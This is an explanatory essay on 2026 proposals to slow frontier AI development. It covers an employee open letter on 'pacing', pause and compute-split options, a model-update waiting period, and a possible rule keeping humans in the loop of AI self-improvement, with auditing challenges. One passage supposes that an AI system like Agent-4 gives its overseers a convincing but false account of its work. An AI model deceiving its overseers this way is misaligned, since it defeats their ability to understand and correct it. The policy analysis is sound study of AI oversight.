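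Other critics focus on politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. He reports that Plan A's authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours reports their range for something like Plan A as 5% to 20%, and adds that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. These odds are a good reason to have other plans ready, but they don't show that Plan A is worse than the alternatives, which Kokotajlo considers even more dangerous.

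### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, within weeks of Plan A, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date when anyone develops AI above a given capability. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

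The letter's signatories want an international effort to prepare ways for everyone to slow AI development together, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They are not asking anyone to slow down now. They say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

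The signatories whose statements Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* want quite different things. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who also signed is "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, Kokotajlo's co-author on transparency, who now works at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. All three could sign because the letter calls only for preparation, much as both groups could support the joint statement because it left out the policies they disagree about. Even so, by one count on the day of publication, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed the letter.

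IFP finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept part of the third claim while doubting the first. A device that shows what a data centre is doing would help ordinary auditors as well as a government watching for the secret intelligence explosion in point 11. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be warier of giving a government the power to stop every company, because the government might use it without good evidence.

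The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also points out that "pacing" covers many possible policies. Slower progress could mean waiting longer for new medicines. Much of the disagreement was bound to appear only when someone proposed a specific policy.

### How could the United States slow its own companies?

The AI Futures Project did so a week later. In Plan A the agreement with China comes before serious regulation at home, but Lifland and colleagues now thought it might be better to start at home and extend the rules to other countries afterwards. They proposed four options:

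- *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally.
- *A split of computing power.* Companies devote a minimum share of it, perhaps 70%, to serving customers, and another share, perhaps 25%, to safety research that they publish.
- *Older models for research.* Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
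- *A limit on risk.* Outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government sets a maximum.

They would begin with the simplest option and move towards the more difficult ones, choosing either the second or the third.

Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 400,000 of them for research and training. Under the new rule, at least 700,000 chips would serve customers and at least 250,000 would do published safety research. That would leave at most 50,000, an eighth of what the company used for research and training before, for everything else, including secret work on more capable models.

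Auditors inside the company would check only that it had published the code and results from the 250,000 chips, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment improved safety or capability, which is often hard to tell. The company could still use those chips to make its models more capable, but it would gain little because its competitors would see how.

The limit would loosen over time. If the company bought another million chips, its free 5% would grow from 50,000 chips to 100,000, and better algorithms would let it do more with each chip. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure how fast AI is improving and adjust the shares.

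Narayanan and Kapoor might like that this rule moves computing power from laboratories to customers. But unlike Plan A's ceiling, it would restrict companies immediately, whether or not AI was close to automating research. If AI develops as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society would give up useful research to slow development that was already slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have even more trouble with the limit on risk, because an assessor would have to estimate the kind of probability that they think nobody can estimate. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping the existential risk from each company below 1% a month. This is much less cautious than it looks, because a constant risk of 1% a month adds up to 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. No government could sensibly keep such a limit for long. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the best option in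 theory, but admit that it is vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials because assessing risk is subjective.

### From a waiting period to a pause

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Until then, he had seen careful development, with companies competing on safety, as a middle way between recklessness and giving up the technology.

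On 30 November he published a second essay with specific proposals, including a waiting period. A company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic will try a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much this would delay AI progress. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimates are very uncertain.

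The delays are short because the company can continue its research with its previous model, losing only the extra help the new one would have given. For the same reason, Lifland's model predicts that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Lifland supports several of Amodei's other proposals, including mandatory testing, risk assessments before a company uses a new model internally, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These are stronger versions of point 8 in the joint statement. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

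Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the US government was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so rules in one country can't be enough.

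In July the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which a deal comes first, and in August it listed a pause as one of four options. By December it was recommending an immediate pause, which took it further from Narayanan and Kapoor. They would rather make each company liable for what its agents do, whereas a general pause would also stop companies that had taken proper precautions.

### Could a rule about human involvement be a twelfth agreement?

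In a 2026 Substack note, Narayanan suggested regulating a much narrower target, fully closed-loop self-improvement. He wrote that it could upset human control, and he thought it would be easier to regulate than superintelligence or computing power above a threshold.

A threshold such as California's 10²⁶ calculations measures the computation used to train a model, and a better algorithm can produce the same capability with less. Superintelligence is difficult to regulate when people can't agree on what it would be. But an inspector could ask whether anyone at a company chose its latest training run, understood what the AI had changed, and could have stopped the run.

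Amodei would set nearly the same limit. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he describes "full RSI" (full recursive self-improvement) as AI building its successor, which builds its own successor, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this. Kokotajlo also wants to prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Under Point 11, governments would only watch for a secret one. A twelfth point could require companies to keep people involved, so that nobody carried out full RSI, even openly.

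The two groups would want different things from a rule to slow AI development. Neither has drafted one, so some entries below are inferences from their other positions.

| Question | AI 2027 authors | Normal-technology authors |
|---|---|---|
| When should the rule start to apply? | As soon as possible, before AI can do all the research | When a company is about to remove people from the loop (inferred) |
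| Who should verify it? | Outside auditors inside companies, then foreign inspectors under a treaty | Independent auditors and ordinary regulators (inferred) |
| What is it for? | Slowing progress until alignment is solved | Keeping people able to understand and intervene (inferred) |
| What if people can't keep up? | Stop or slow the research (inferred) | Give people better tools, and restrict what the AI can do (inferred) |

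Whether the rule slowed AI would depend on how much work it left to people, as in the earlier bottleneck formula. Suppose a company's AI agents propose 2,000 experiments a week and the law requires a researcher to spend half an hour on each. That takes 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time. If the agents become ten times faster, the company needs 250 reviewers or must leave most proposals waiting. But if the law lets one person approve all 20,000 experiments with a single signature, it won't slow the work, and the person will learn nothing about the experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against such rubber-stamping, and would probably prefer researchers to set the direction and closely examine the most unusual or risky experiments.

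Companies might not want to remove people from AI research. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that researchers and AI systems working together would reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI working alone. Both work at Meta, which is itself trying to build advanced AI. If they are right, the rule would hardly disadvantage companies, and they would have no reason to evade it. But *AI 2027* predicts that people will become the slowest part of the process. If that happens, every company would gain by quietly leaving them out, and enforcing the rule would require determined inspectors.

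Auditors would have a hard job. Lifland and colleagues point out that they need to be able to tell when a company is using AI to automate its research. They would also have to tell whether a person was really involved in the research or only signed off on it, and the records look the same in both cases. An auditor could pick a recent experiment at random and ask the person responsible why the company ran it and what would have made them stop it. Someone who could only repeat the AI's summary would fail. This resembles the work outside evaluators do at Anthropic and OpenAI, except that a law would have to guarantee the auditors' access.

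A modest version of the rule could plausibly be a twelfth point of agreement. It would forbid companies to let AI design and train a more capable successor unless named people understood the important changes and could stop the process. Outside auditors would check that both conditions were met. Narayanan and Kapoor could support the rule as ordinary control of a risky activity, and it would restrict very little if they are right that some research will always need people. The AI 2027 authors could support it as a minimum, but they would worry that a system like Agent-4 could give the people overseeing it a convincing but false explanation of its work.

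Both groups could agree that people must understand the research, but that would not be an agreement to slow AI down. They would disagree as soon as the people in charge could no longer follow the research. AI 2027 would call for the company to stop until they could. Narayanan and Kapoor might let it continue if better tools helped its staff catch up. A company racing its competitors would probably say that it already had such tools.
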